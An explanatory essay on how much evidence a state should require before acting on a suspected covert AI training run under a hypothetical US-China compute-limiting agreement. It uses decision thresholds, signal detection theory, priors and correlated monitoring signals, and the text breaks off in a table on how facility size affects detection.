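# How much evidence a state should require before acting on a suspected violation of an AI agreement

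## The choice a state faces when monitoring suggests cheating

When two states agree to limit a technology, each has to decide how sure it must be that the other is cheating before it acts. Arms control has long raised this question, since the evidence is seldom conclusive. In 1963 American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests, partly because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that Moscow had proposed three on-site inspections a year while Washington asked for seven, and that each number was a political judgment about how much doubt to accept. An agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI) would raise the same question, and it may be harder to answer because a rival could gain a permanent lead while a state waits for proof.

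In a hypothetical case, two rival powers have agreed to declare every large AI training run in advance and to let each other monitor it. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model, and it counts as large if it uses more than a fixed amount of computation. A secret run above that limit would violate the agreement. Analysts in the monitoring state later notice a new, undeclared building in the other country, the suspected state. Satellite images show cooling equipment and an electrical substation big enough for tens of thousands of AI chips. The building might house a secret training run, but it might also be a commercial data centre that serves existing AI models to customers, which the agreement allows, or a military computing site that trains no models. The analysts can't tell which from the images, and their government has to decide what to do.

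The case resembles one that Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, describes for the United States and China. In Daley's version, a jointly run technical body compares records of chip use with chip inventories and asks for access to a site when the evidence suggests a breach.

No such agreement exists as of early December 2026. In September, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The dialogue covers model testing and serious incidents, but according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), it includes no commitment to slow AI development. In mid-November, public statements still did not define a reportable incident or say what should follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,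 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Days later in Shenzhen, according to Bessent, the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). None of this limits what either country may train, so there is no verified limit to violate. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep it that way for now, arguing in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that the talks should exchange technical practices and should not aim at arms control or a binding treaty. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

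### Why computing hardware is the thing to monitor

AI advances through better algorithms and more computation, and computation is easier to monitor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations. The paper notes that AI chips are expensive and specialised, and that a frontier model needs thousands of them. Because the chip supply chain is concentrated, states could track new chips from the point of production. Satellites can't detect an algorithm, and a researcher can carry one in memory, so the proposal has to rely on interviews and whistleblowers to monitor research into algorithms.

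Installed chips draw power, give off heat and need fast networks between them. Daley calls a large run "a reasonably visible industrial event", and the evidence is especially useful because it can appear before the model is finished. Data centres could also keep logs of how their chips were used, and future chips might provide cryptographic evidence of their use without revealing what the developer was training. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence and law-enforcement agencies look for undeclared chips by combining supply-chain records, power consumption data, open sources, insider tips and short-notice inspections.

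This evidence is much better at showing that a cluster exists than at showing what it does. The same machines may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, sometimes in the same week. To learn whether a run crossed the limit, a monitor might want data on utilisation, network traffic and the training workload. Those data could also reveal how quickly the other state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are, so even a complying state has legitimate reasons to keep inspectors out. In the example, a refusal to open the building would make the monitoring state somewhat more suspicious, but it would not establish whether the run crossed the limit.

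Computation is also only a proxy for capability, which is the two states' real concern. Daley gives the main ways the two can diverge. Developers find more efficient algorithms, so a run below the limit produces a model the limit was meant to prevent. They can also get new capabilities from a finished model by letting it compute for longer when it answers. And a cheat could split one big run among several firms or countries, keeping each piece below the limit.

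### What breakout means for AI

In nuclear diplomacy, breakout usually means rushing to get enough material for a bomb. The endpoint is less clear for AI. Breakout time here is how long a violator needs, from the start of cheating, to gain an advantage that others can no longer undo.

Two mechanisms could produce such an advantage. The first is that a trained model is a file. A state can stop a project during training by cutting off the chips or the electricity, but once the developer has finished the model and stored copies elsewhere, even destroying the data centre would not eliminate it. Daley writes that a regime that detects a run only at that point "provides information, not a warning". The second mechanism is AI that does AI research. If models take over the work of improving models, Scher and colleagues expect that the resulting feedback loop could produce substantially superhuman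 AI within months or a few years, and a rival that started the loop late might never catch up.

Whether a lead would last is in dispute. Leads have so far been short. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Daley leaves both possibilities open. If small leads stay temporary, both powers gain from warning each other about large training runs, but if a big enough lead is decisive, the state in front has little reason to accept monitoring. Nobody has yet observed a breakout, so any figure for breakout time is an estimate, and a government should expect its analysts to disagree widely about it.

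The response window is the part of the breakout time in which a response can still take effect. Suppose breakout takes twelve months and the analysts spot the building four months after the secret run began, leaving eight months. If an embargo on chips and spare parts needs two months to slow the work, the monitoring state has six months to start one. It can spend part of that time looking for better evidence. But the analysts do not know when the run began, or whether there is one, so the real window could be much shorter than they estimate.

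Even so, months are a long time compared with what other AI crises might allow. American and Chinese security experts have warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, as AsiaOne reported in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). A secret training run is slow enough that a state can consider waiting, though waiting has its own drawbacks.

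### The four outcomes

The monitoring state either acts or holds back, and the suspected state is either cheating or complying.

| | Suspected state is cheating | Suspected state is complying |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring state acts** | Justified action | False alarm |
| **Monitoring state holds back** | Missed violation | Correct restraint |

A false alarm is a signal that wrongly identifies a complying state as a violator, or an action taken on such a signal. The damage starts when a state acts. A complying government that faces an embargo anyway learns that compliance does not protect it. It may leave the agreement, retaliate through trade or cyberattacks, or, if the response was armed, fight back. Both powers would then train AI without limits, and the monitoring state would have caused the race it signed the agreement to avoid. It would also have lost credibility that it will need when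 a later warning is true.

During the war with Iran in spring 2026, the US military nearly intercepted a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. The report said that the ship, which was in the Middle East, was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. It circulated within the military, which began planning a response (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026). An analyst at US Special Operations Command had generated the report with a large language model, and according to Biddle, in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026), the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Officials found the error shortly before the planned operation (Mehta, *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*, 2026). The case did not involve an AI agreement, but it shows that false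 alarms can come from false evidence as well as from honest misreadings of unclear images.

A missed violation is a real violation that the monitoring state does not detect or act on in time. The main danger is that the rival gains a lead that can't be reversed. The monitoring state keeps to the limit while the rival trains past it, and by the time the violation is clear, sanctions can punish the rival but can't take its model away. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want a worldwide halt, also argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods could escape human control and kill everyone, including the violator's own citizens, in which case it would hardly matter which country was ahead.

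Justified action averts some or all of that harm, but it has drawbacks. To win over allies or a joint inspection body, a government usually has to show what it knows. The suspected state then learns how sharp the satellite pictures are or which of its officials talked, and it will hide the next site better. Because violators seldom confess, a correct accusation can provoke retaliation as easily as a mistaken one, and the agreement may still collapse.

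Correct restraint does the least harm of the four outcomes, since the agreement survives and the intelligence sources stay secret. But the building remains unexplained, and domestic opponents of the agreement can point to it. Daley expects such opponents to use any remaining uncertainty to demand stricter assurance. That means more intrusive monitoring, which the other side will resist as spying. The monitoring state also cannot be sure it chose well, because correct restraint can look exactly like a missed violation for as long as the response window stays open.

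The decision depends on the difference that acting makes in each column of the table. The benefit of acting (B) is the loss that a response averts if the suspected state is cheating. B can be small even when the violation is catastrophic, because a response that comes too late averts very little. The harm from wrongful action (C) is the loss that a response causes if the suspected state is complying. Exposing sources reduces B and adds to C.

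### How evidence changes the probability

The government also needs some idea of how likely it is that the building hides a violation. Suppose that before the satellite images arrived its analysts had put the chance of cheating at 10 per cent. That is the prior probability, how likely a violation was judged to be before the new evidence came in. Suppose too that signs like these would turn up in nine out of ten cases where a state was cheating, and in one out of ten where it was complying. The likelihood ratio says how many times more probable the evidence is if the state is cheating than if it is complying, and here it is nine. (All these figures are illustrative.)

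Among a hundred states in the same position, ten would cheat and ninety would comply. Nine of the cheating states would have a suspicious building, and so would nine of the complying ones. Half of the eighteen states with such a building would therefore be cheating, so the posterior probability (p), the probability of a violation given the evidence, is 50 per cent. It is not 90 per cent, even though a cheating state is nine times as likely as a complying one to have a suspicious building, because complying states are nine times as common.

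The false alarm probability (alpha) is the chance that a check flags a complying party, and the miss probability (beta) is the chance that it fails to flag a violating one. Both are 10 per cent in this example for convenience, but the rates in real AI monitoring may differ.

To decide how to respond to a posterior of 50 per cent, the government needs an action threshold (p*), the posterior probability above which a given response has a better expected outcome than the alternative. The threshold depends on B and C. A request to visit the site does little harm if the suspected state is innocent, while a missile strike on the site could start a war. At 50 per cent, the government could plausibly be right to request a visit but badly wrong to launch a strike.

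## Deriving the threshold from the costs of the two errors

To see why a 50 per cent chance of cheating can justify a site visit and still be far too low for a missile strike, take a single response and compare it with holding back. With probability p the suspected state is cheating and the response averts a loss of B; otherwise it causes a loss of C. On average, acting saves pB and costs (1 − p)C, so the monitoring state does better by acting when

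pB > (1 − p)C.

Collecting the terms in p gives p(B + C) > C, so the action threshold is

p* = C / (B + C).

If wrongful action would do as much harm as rightful action would avert, the state should act once cheating is more likely than not. If wrongful action would do three times as much harm, the threshold rises to 75 per cent.

Analysts also need to know how strong a particular piece of evidence has to be, and for that odds are more convenient than probabilities. A 5 per cent chance of cheating means odds of 19 to 1 in favour of compliance. New evidence multiplies the odds of cheating by the likelihood ratio, and the first inequality holds when the resulting odds exceed C/B. The evidence is therefore strong enough when

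likelihood ratio > (C/B) × prior odds of compliance.

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* derives the same rule from a table of four payoffs like the outcome table in the previous section. Only the difference within each column matters, so a loss that the state will suffer whether or not it acts does not affect the threshold.

### Suspending the agreement or striking the site

Suppose the analysts now put the prior probability of a violation at the undeclared building at 5 per cent, half the earlier figure. All numbers about the building, here and below, are illustrative. One response is to suspend the agreement until the other government explains the site. If that government is cheating, suspension lets the monitoring state resume its own training and avoid falling far behind, which averts a loss of 6 units. If it is complying, the two sides lose some months of restraint and some trust, a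 loss of 1 unit. The threshold probability is therefore 1/7, or about 14 per cent, and the likelihood ratio of the evidence must exceed 1/6 × 19, or about 3.2.

A missile strike might avert more, say 9 units, but if the building is an ordinary data centre, the monitoring state has attacked a complying nuclear power, at a loss of 20. The threshold is then 20/29, or 69 per cent, and the required likelihood ratio is about 42. The satellite evidence has a ratio of nine, which raises the probability of cheating from 5 to 32 per cent, high enough to justify suspending the agreement but far below the threshold for a strike.

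The table shows what happens when one input doubles.

| | Suspension: threshold | Suspension: ratio needed | Strike: threshold | Strike: ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 14% | 3.2 | 69% | 42 |
| B doubled | 8% | 1.6 | 53% | 21 |
| C doubled | 25% | 6.3 | 82% | 84 |
| B and C both doubled | 14% | 3.2 | 69% | 42 |
| Prior doubled to 10% | 14% | 1.5 | 69% | 20 |

Doubling the prior doesn't change the threshold, which depends only on the stakes, but it starts the state closer to the threshold, so weaker evidence is enough to reach it. Doubling both stakes changes neither the threshold nor the evidence needed. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, uses that fact against the common argument that criminal trials need strict proof because the stakes are high, since high stakes make wrongful acquittals worse too. None of these changes alters the decision about the building,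 because the strike would need a likelihood ratio of 10 even if B and the prior both doubled.

B is easy to overstate, because it covers only the loss that the response can avert. Suppose a successful breakout would do the monitoring state 100 units of harm, but the strike would avert only 9 of them because the rival may have a second site or a copy of the half-trained model. An official who used 100 for B instead of 9 would get a threshold of 17 per cent, and the satellite evidence would seem to justify war. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) make the same point about disease in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*. If no treatment works, a missed diagnosis may do little extra harm, however deadly the illness.

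B also has to be net of the damage a correct response causes. If a strike on a real violator would start a war worse than the loss the strike averts, B is negative, and no amount of proof would justify striking.

### Signal detection theory

So far, the building has either looked suspicious or not, but evidence from real monitoring varies in degree. A site may draw slightly more power than its stated purpose needs, or far more. Signal detection theory deals with evidence of this kind. Engineers developed it in the 1950s for electronic signals, and psychologists later adopted it.

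The observer combines the evidence about a site into one score. Cheating sites have a higher average score than complying sites, but the scores overlap, so some innocent data centres score higher than some secret training sites. The sensitivity, or d-prime, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion is the score above which the observer answers "yes", the site is cheating.

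Better sensors and analysts raise d-prime, whereas moving the criterion reduces one error only by increasing the other. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this trade-off with breast cancer screening. If radiologists follow up every case with at least a 5 per cent chance of cancer, they might catch 80 of 100 cancers and wrongly flag 20 of 100 healthy women. Lowering the cutoff to 2 per cent might catch 95 of the cancers but would flag 50 of the healthy women.

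Plotting hits against false alarms for every possible criterion gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic. It starts at the corner where the observer never says yes, climbs steeply, then flattens towards the corner where the observer always says yes. The slope at each point equals the likelihood ratio of a score exactly at the corresponding criterion. The best criterion is the one where the slope equals (C/B) times the prior odds of compliance, which is the evidence rule again. Swets and colleagues credit the formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox in 1954. Landy notes that Green and Swets's 1966 book used an "ideal observer" who follows such a rule as a standard for judging real people.

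If both error rates are 10 per cent, as in the example, and the two distributions are bell-shaped and equally wide, d-prime is about 2.6. The best criterion for suspension would then flag 4 per cent of complying sites and 80 per cent of cheating ones. The best criterion for a strike would flag 0.3 per cent of complying sites and 43 per cent of cheating ones, so a state that struck only on adequate evidence would not strike in more than half of the cases where a site was cheating. If d-prime were 1, the best criterion for suspension would flag only about a quarter of cheating sites, and the best criterion for a strike would flag fewer than one in a thousand.

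The calculation also gives analysts a reason to report the score itself, not only whether it lies above the midpoint between the two averages. A report that the score is above the midpoint has a likelihood ratio of nine, which is enough for suspension. But that ratio averages over strong and weak cases. A score barely above the midpoint is about as likely to come from a complying site as from a cheating one, and a government that knew the score was that low should not suspend anything.

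A real agreement would rely on several checks, such as verifying chip inventories and monitoring what the declared chips are doing. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of the weakest check, since a rational violator will try to get past that one. A government that estimated that chance from its best satellite would therefore be too confident that an unflagged rival was complying.

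The prior can move the best criterion a long way, as Kaivanto and Steel show with a calculation for tuberculosis. They take an older estimate that wrongly diagnosing a healthy person costs 1/400 as much as missing a case, and apply it to a hypothetical test with a d-prime of 1. At a prevalence of 0.05 per cent, their figure for the United States, the best criterion flags under 2 per cent of healthy people and catches about 14 per cent of the sick. With the same test and costs in Lusaka province in Zambia, where the disease was about 17 times as common, the best criterion flags 78 per cent of healthy people and catches 96 per cent of the sick.

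People do not make such large adjustments by instinct. Landy reports that in experiments, when one state of the world is much more common or one error is much worse, people typically move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. Airport baggage screeners face both conditions, because bombs are very rare and missing one is disastrous. Treaty monitors would be in much the same position, which is a reason to calculate the threshold before a crisis.

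### Fixing the false alarm rate first

An older method, proposed in 1933 by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, requires no prior or table of costs. The tester first fixes the probability of a false alarm, then chooses the test that catches the most real cases within that limit. Neyman and Pearson proved that, when choosing between two fully specified hypotheses, the best such test is a cutoff on the likelihood ratio. This method and the cost-based one therefore rank evidence in the same order and differ only in where they set the cutoff.

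Suppose the two powers agree that monitors may flag at most 1 per cent of complying sites. With a d-prime of 2.6, the monitors would catch about 59 per cent of violations. The powers can set this limit without estimating how likely cheating is, which is an advantage between rivals because the suspected state will always put its own probability of cheating at zero. Engineers could also check whether the equipment stays within the limit by running it on sites that both sides know to be complying. Swets and colleagues think a fixed limit makes sense when a decision-maker can name a false alarm rate beyond which the system would be intolerable.

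A seismology paper, *Event identification for test ban control*, starts from the opposite error, a missed violation. It treats deterring secret nuclear tests as the purpose of monitoring, so governments would first make a political choice about how likely it should be that an explosion is exposed. Decision theory would then show whether seismologists could reach that level without too many false alarms about earthquakes. This method separates the political choice from the technical limits of the instruments, and it can show that the instruments are not good enough.

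Choosing a fixed false-alarm limit still implies a judgment about the costs of the two errors. Kaivanto and Steel work backwards from the 5 per cent significance level used in science to the values that would justify it, and find that the answer depends on the prior and on the quality of the test. By the same method, the 1 per cent limit is the best choice only if C is about three-quarters of B when the prior is 5 per cent, or about 1.6 times B when the prior is 10 per cent. A treaty that applied one limit to every response would be too strict for some and much too loose for others. Two governments can sensibly agree on a fixed rate for when monitors should raise an alarm, but that rate is a poor basis for deciding whether to start a war over one.

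### The same rule in medicine and law

Physicians have used the threshold formula for decades. Pauker and Kassirer compared the net benefit of treating a sick patient with the net harm of treating a healthy one, and obtained a probability of disease above which a doctor should treat. Their 1980 paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added the option of ordering a test first, which produces two thresholds. The test is worth its risks only when the probability falls between them. Below the lower threshold the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one the doctor should treat without testing.

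A test is useful only if its result could change the decision. If the prior probability of cheating is 5 per cent, a suspicious satellite image raises it to 32 per cent, while an unremarkable one lowers it to under 1 per cent. Those results fall on opposite sides of the threshold for suspension, so the image is useful in deciding whether to suspend. Both are far below the threshold for a strike, so the image alone would not help a government that was considering only a strike.

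American civil courts find for the plaintiff when the claim is more likely true than not, which is the right threshold if B and C are equal. Kaplow, a law professor at Harvard, found little justification for this rule in the legal literature beyond the lack of an obvious reason to do otherwise. He asks whether anyone would accept it in medicine, where surgeons would operate whenever a disease was more than 50 per cent likely, regardless of the disease or the operation. Regulators don't follow such a rule either. An agency may approve a drug that helps fewer than half of the patients who take it, if the benefit is dramatic and the side effects are mild.

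For decisions about future conduct, such as whether to permit a merger, Kaplow multiplies three quantities: how common harmful cases are relative to benign ones, how strongly the evidence points to harm, and how much society gains by stopping a harmful act relative to what it loses by stopping a benign one. These correspond to the prior odds, the likelihood ratio and the ratio of B to C. Kaplow argues that punishing past conduct needs a different analysis, because a proof standard mainly affects what people do beforehand. A lower standard deters more wrongdoing but also more innocent activity. Responding to a suspected training run may stop the run and will also influence what other states build later. The formula covers only the first effect, so the analysis must also include how a rival would react to a known threshold.

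### Costs without a common scale

Medical researchers can sometimes measure the costs of the two errors. Kaivanto and Steel cite a 1991 study of childhood lead screening in which a false alarm cost $105 more than a correct all-clear, while a missed case cost $1,798 more than a case caught. Those figures imply a threshold of about 5.5 per cent. Nobody has comparable data on the harm from lost trust between two nuclear powers, or from living under a rival's permanent lead. Many people would also deny that lives, national independence and the survival of a treaty can be measured on a single scale.

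The rule requires less than this objection assumes, because it uses only the ratio of C to B. Swets and colleagues advise decision-makers who can't or won't estimate the separate costs to estimate the ratio directly. Often a government doesn't even need an estimate of the ratio, only to know whether it is below a threshold. With a 5 per cent prior and evidence of strength nine, for example, the odds of cheating are 9 to 19, so the state should act if C is less than 0.47 times B. Ministers then have to judge only whether wrongly suspending the agreement would be less than about half as bad as the loss that suspension could avert, which they can do without estimating either one separately.

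A government that refuses to make the comparison still implies one by what it does. If it holds back when the probability of a violation is 32 per cent, it has behaved as if C were more than 0.47 times B. Kaivanto and Steel call such implied values a reconstruction that need not match anyone's actual motives, but officials can still ask whether they would defend the ratio in public. The objection is a strong reason not to treat the thresholds as precise. The 14 per cent threshold for suspension is no more exact than the guesses that went into it, and two well-informed ministers who rank a treaty and a military advantage differently will get different thresholds without either having made a mistake.

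### When either error could be catastrophic

As B grows without limit, the threshold falls towards zero, which seems to justify acting on almost any suspicion. Officials have made this argument before. In a 2006 book, the journalist Ron Suskind attributed what became known as the "one percent doctrine" to US Vice President Dick Cheney. It held that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as though it were certain.

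In the formula, a 1 per cent threshold means that B is 99 times C. At that threshold, the monitoring state would strike the undeclared building before any satellite had photographed the site, because the 5 per cent prior is already above 1 per cent. It could hold back only if it found evidence at least five times as likely to come from a complying state as from a cheating one. The suspected state would in effect have to prove its innocence for this building and for every large building it put up afterwards.

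The doctrine omits C, but a false alarm between nuclear powers may be catastrophic too. Suppose that a war and a successful breakout would be equally disastrous, and that a strike lowers the chance of disaster by 9 percentage points if the state is cheating and raises it by 20 if the state is complying. The size of the disaster appears in both B and C and cancels out, so the threshold is again 69 per cent, whether the disaster would kill a million people or everyone.

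The cancellation fails if one disaster is much worse than the other. Scher and colleagues fear that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, which would be much worse than the war. If the monitoring state counts the AI disaster as ten times as bad as the war, B rises to 90 and the threshold drops to 18 per cent, so the satellite evidence would justify a strike. Any factor above about five would also justify one. A government that holds such a view can't dismiss the argument for striking just because the evidence is weak.

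But it has to apply the same weight to C. A wrongful strike would probably end the agreement, which would make the AI disaster more likely. If that added only 5 percentage points to its probability, C would rise from 20 to 70 and the threshold to 44 per cent, above the 32 per cent that the evidence supports. Nobody can estimate these percentages with much confidence, but the effect on C makes fear of superintelligence a weaker argument for striking early than it first appears.

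### Deciding with ranges

No government will have exact inputs, but it can try a range of them and see whether the decision changes. If the prior and the ratio C/B could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the strike needs a likelihood ratio between 10 and 173. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of nine falls short throughout that range, so officials who disagree about every input can still agree not to strike. Suspension needs a ratio between 0.75 and 13. Nine is enough over most of that range, but not if cheating is at its least likely and wrongful suspension at its most costly. Within these ranges, disagreement about the inputs can therefore change only the decision to suspend.

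If the disagreement persists, the state can use a minimax-regret rule, which picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best alternative would have been. In its simplest form, the rule ignores probabilities. Wrongful action brings a regret of C and wrongful restraint a regret of B, so the state acts whenever B is larger than C. This is the expected-cost rule with the probability of cheating fixed at 50 per cent. Whenever B is larger, the state would suspend the agreement even with no evidence of cheating, which is absurd as a standing policy.

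Minimax regret works better when officials can put limits on the probability. In the case that the ranges left open, B is 6 and C is 2, so the threshold for suspension is 25 per cent. With priors between 2.5 and 10 per cent, the probability of cheating after the satellite evidence is between 19 and 50 per cent. Compared with holding back, suspending has an expected cost 0.5 units higher at the low end of that range and 2 units lower at the high end, so the rule favours suspension. But the result depends entirely on the ends of the range, and an official who wants to act can always argue for a higher top end or a larger B. If the government lets B grow without limit, the rule will favour acting on any suspicion, just as the one percent doctrine did.

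## The prior probability of cheating and what a monitoring signal adds to it

The 5 per cent prior for the undeclared building and the likelihood ratio of nine for the satellite images were both assumptions. A real government would have to estimate them. It can base the prior mainly on what it knows about the rival, with some help from history. The likelihood ratio is harder to estimate because it depends partly on how often monitoring raises an alarm at complying sites, and for AI that rate is mostly unknown.

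### What a prior can rest on

An estimate of the prior can start with the rival's gain from cheating, which is large if a lead in AI would be permanent and small if other countries would soon catch up. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a proposal for a verified slowdown by the United States and China. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the proposal, the group calculates that a state that hid 1.5 per cent of its computing power would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. A rival that accepted this calculation would have little reason to cheat. But the prior depends on what the rival's leaders believe, and they may expect to reach a decisive advantage much sooner.

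Past conduct can also inform the prior. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a think tank working paper, argues that AI chip smuggling to China was predictable because China has a long history of smuggling American technology and penalties have been rare. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents reached China this way through 2025. (An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.) That record should raise an American analyst's prior somewhat, but the smugglers broke US export controls, which China never agreed to, and a government can ignore a rival's laws while keeping its own promises. The record is therefore better evidence that China could obtain undeclared chips than that it would break a treaty.

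Analysts can also ask how often states have violated comparable treaties, though the answer depends on which treaties they compare. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after it joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Daley draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain that the convention is so hard to verify because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, whereas missile silos are large, fixed and easy to tell apart from civilian industry. Daley places large AI clusters between the two, so an analyst could defend either comparison, but would probably get a higher prior from the one with biological weapons. Any such count also omits undetected violations.

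A state can also easily confuse priors for different time periods. If two out of twenty comparable treaties were violated within ten years, that suggests a prior of 10 per cent for the first decade of an AI agreement, but only about 1 per cent for any one year of it.

Finally, earlier inspections that found nothing should lower the prior. Suppose an inspection catches 80 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of complying states. A clean result is then about a fifth as likely from a cheating state as from a complying one, so it lowers a 5 per cent prior to about 1 per cent. (These figures, like those below, are illustrative.) But inspectors mostly visit the sites they know about. If half of all violations would happen elsewhere, even perfect inspections of the known sites could lower the 5 per cent prior only to 2.6 per cent, however often the inspectors went back. A clean result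 also goes out of date, since a secret run could start the week after the inspectors leave.

### Why officials start from different priors

Two agencies in the same government can look at the same evidence and reach prior probabilities of cheating that differ by a factor of ten or more. A foreign ministry that negotiated the agreement knows the officials on the other side and has a stake in the agreement's success. A military intelligence service spends its time on the rival's weapons programmes and will take the blame for any surprise. Each may also have secret information that it doesn't share.

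The table shows how the decision about the undeclared building depends on the prior, with the same costs as before. The last two columns give the likelihood ratio the evidence would need.

| Prior | Probability after the satellite images | Ratio needed to suspend the agreement | Ratio needed to strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 17 | 220 |
| 5% | 32% | 3.2 | 42 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.17 | 2.2 |

An official who starts with a 50 per cent probability of cheating would launch a strike based on the images alone. The same official would suspend the agreement even if the evidence were five times as likely to come from a complying state as from a cheating one. An official whose prior is above 69 per cent would strike without any evidence.

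A hostile prior can also distort how people read the evidence. Someone convinced that the rival is cheating may treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a sign of guilt, and a decision to let them in as a sign that the rival has already moved the chips. These readings can't both be right, because if refusing inspectors is evidence of cheating, letting them in must be at least weak evidence against it. Investigators later found a similar habit in American intelligence on Iraq. Analysts can also count the same fact twice, for example by using chip smuggling to set a high prior and then citing it again as new evidence about the building.

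Disagreements about the prior probability of cheating often look like technical disagreements. Both sides in the dispute over a complete nuclear test ban made genuine technical claims. As Daley recounts from Nancy Gallagher's history, opponents stressed the assumptions that made cheating easiest to hide, while supporters stressed how hard evasion would be in practice and what would happen to a state that was caught.

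Intelligence services could help by reporting the likelihood ratio separately from the prior. In the table, evidence with a ratio below 2.2 would persuade none of the three officials to strike, and evidence with a ratio above 220 would persuade all of them. Between those values, the decision depends on the official's prior, which ministers should debate openly.

### One violator among 200 sites

The prior so far has been for a single building. A monitoring agency would watch many sites at once, so most of its alarms would be false even with good equipment.

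Suppose the rival has 200 monitored sites, and analysts see a 5 per cent chance that one of them hosts a violation. A check catches 80 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of complying sites, so its likelihood ratio is 80, far higher than that of the satellite images. On average, one round of checks produces 0.04 correct alarms (80 per cent of 0.05) and 2 false ones (1 per cent of 200), so only about 2 per cent of alarms are correct.

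The prior probability that any particular site is cheating is only 1 in 4,000. Even if every site complies, a round of checks has an 87 per cent chance of flagging at least one of them. A government that ran the checks every month would get about 24 false alarms a year, and if it treated each one as probable cheating, the agreement would not last long.

Reducing false alarms improves the reliability of an alarm much more than catching more violations does. A check that caught every violation would raise the share of correct alarms only from 2.0 to 2.4 per cent. If the check wrongly flagged only 0.12 per cent of complying sites, 14 per cent of alarms would be correct, just enough to justify suspending the agreement. To justify a strike, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 checks.

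A government therefore has to ask how its analysts found a suspicious site. The 5 per cent prior for the undeclared building makes sense only if something singled it out before the analysts weighed the images. If they had instead found it by scanning 200 similar buildings, with a 5 per cent chance of a violation somewhere among them, the same images would have raised the probability for that building to about 0.2 per cent, not 32 per cent.

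### When a second signal adds less than it seems to

Suppose a second signal arrives about a site the check has flagged, and this signal is 20 times as likely if the site is cheating as if it is not. If the two signals are independent, the government can multiply the odds by 20, and the probability of cheating rises from 2 to about 29 per cent. That is enough to suspend the agreement, but still not enough to strike.

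Independence here means that, among complying sites, those that set off the first check are no more likely than the rest to set off the second, and likewise among cheating sites. This is often false. Suppose the first check uses satellite images and the second uses electricity records. Taken alone, the second flags 80 per cent of cheating sites and 4 per cent of complying ones. But a complying site that looks suspicious in satellite images is probably a big commercial data centre, and those use a lot of electricity. If half of the complying sites that set off the first check also set off the second, the ratio falls from 20 to 1.6, and the probability of a violation rises only to about 3 per cent.

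*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes satellite and power monitoring as independent channels that narrow the search more together than either does alone. That is reasonable when the aim is to find data centres, since a building that looks ordinary may still have an unusual power load. But the two channels share their main source of error when monitors are checking whether a known data centre is running a forbidden workload. In the extreme case, three agencies pass a minister the same report, which is still only one signal. If an AI system invented that report, as in the Chinese ship case, all three copies are wrong.

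*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six "largely independent" layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices that record either the data passing between chips or physical measurements such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A technical alarm and a human source can reinforce each other well, because a fault in a power meter is unrelated to whether an engineer is lying. Two human sources may reinforce each other less, because whistleblowing and interviews both depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A small and loyal team could defeat both.

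### What satellites and electricity records can detect

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, give the most detailed public account of how a facility's size affects its detection. The table summarises their account for facilities that nobody is trying to hide.

| Size in H100 equivalents | Continuous power | Visible cooling equipment | Other users with a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|
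| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | Other large data centres, cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Hospitals, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-size businesses in the United States alone |

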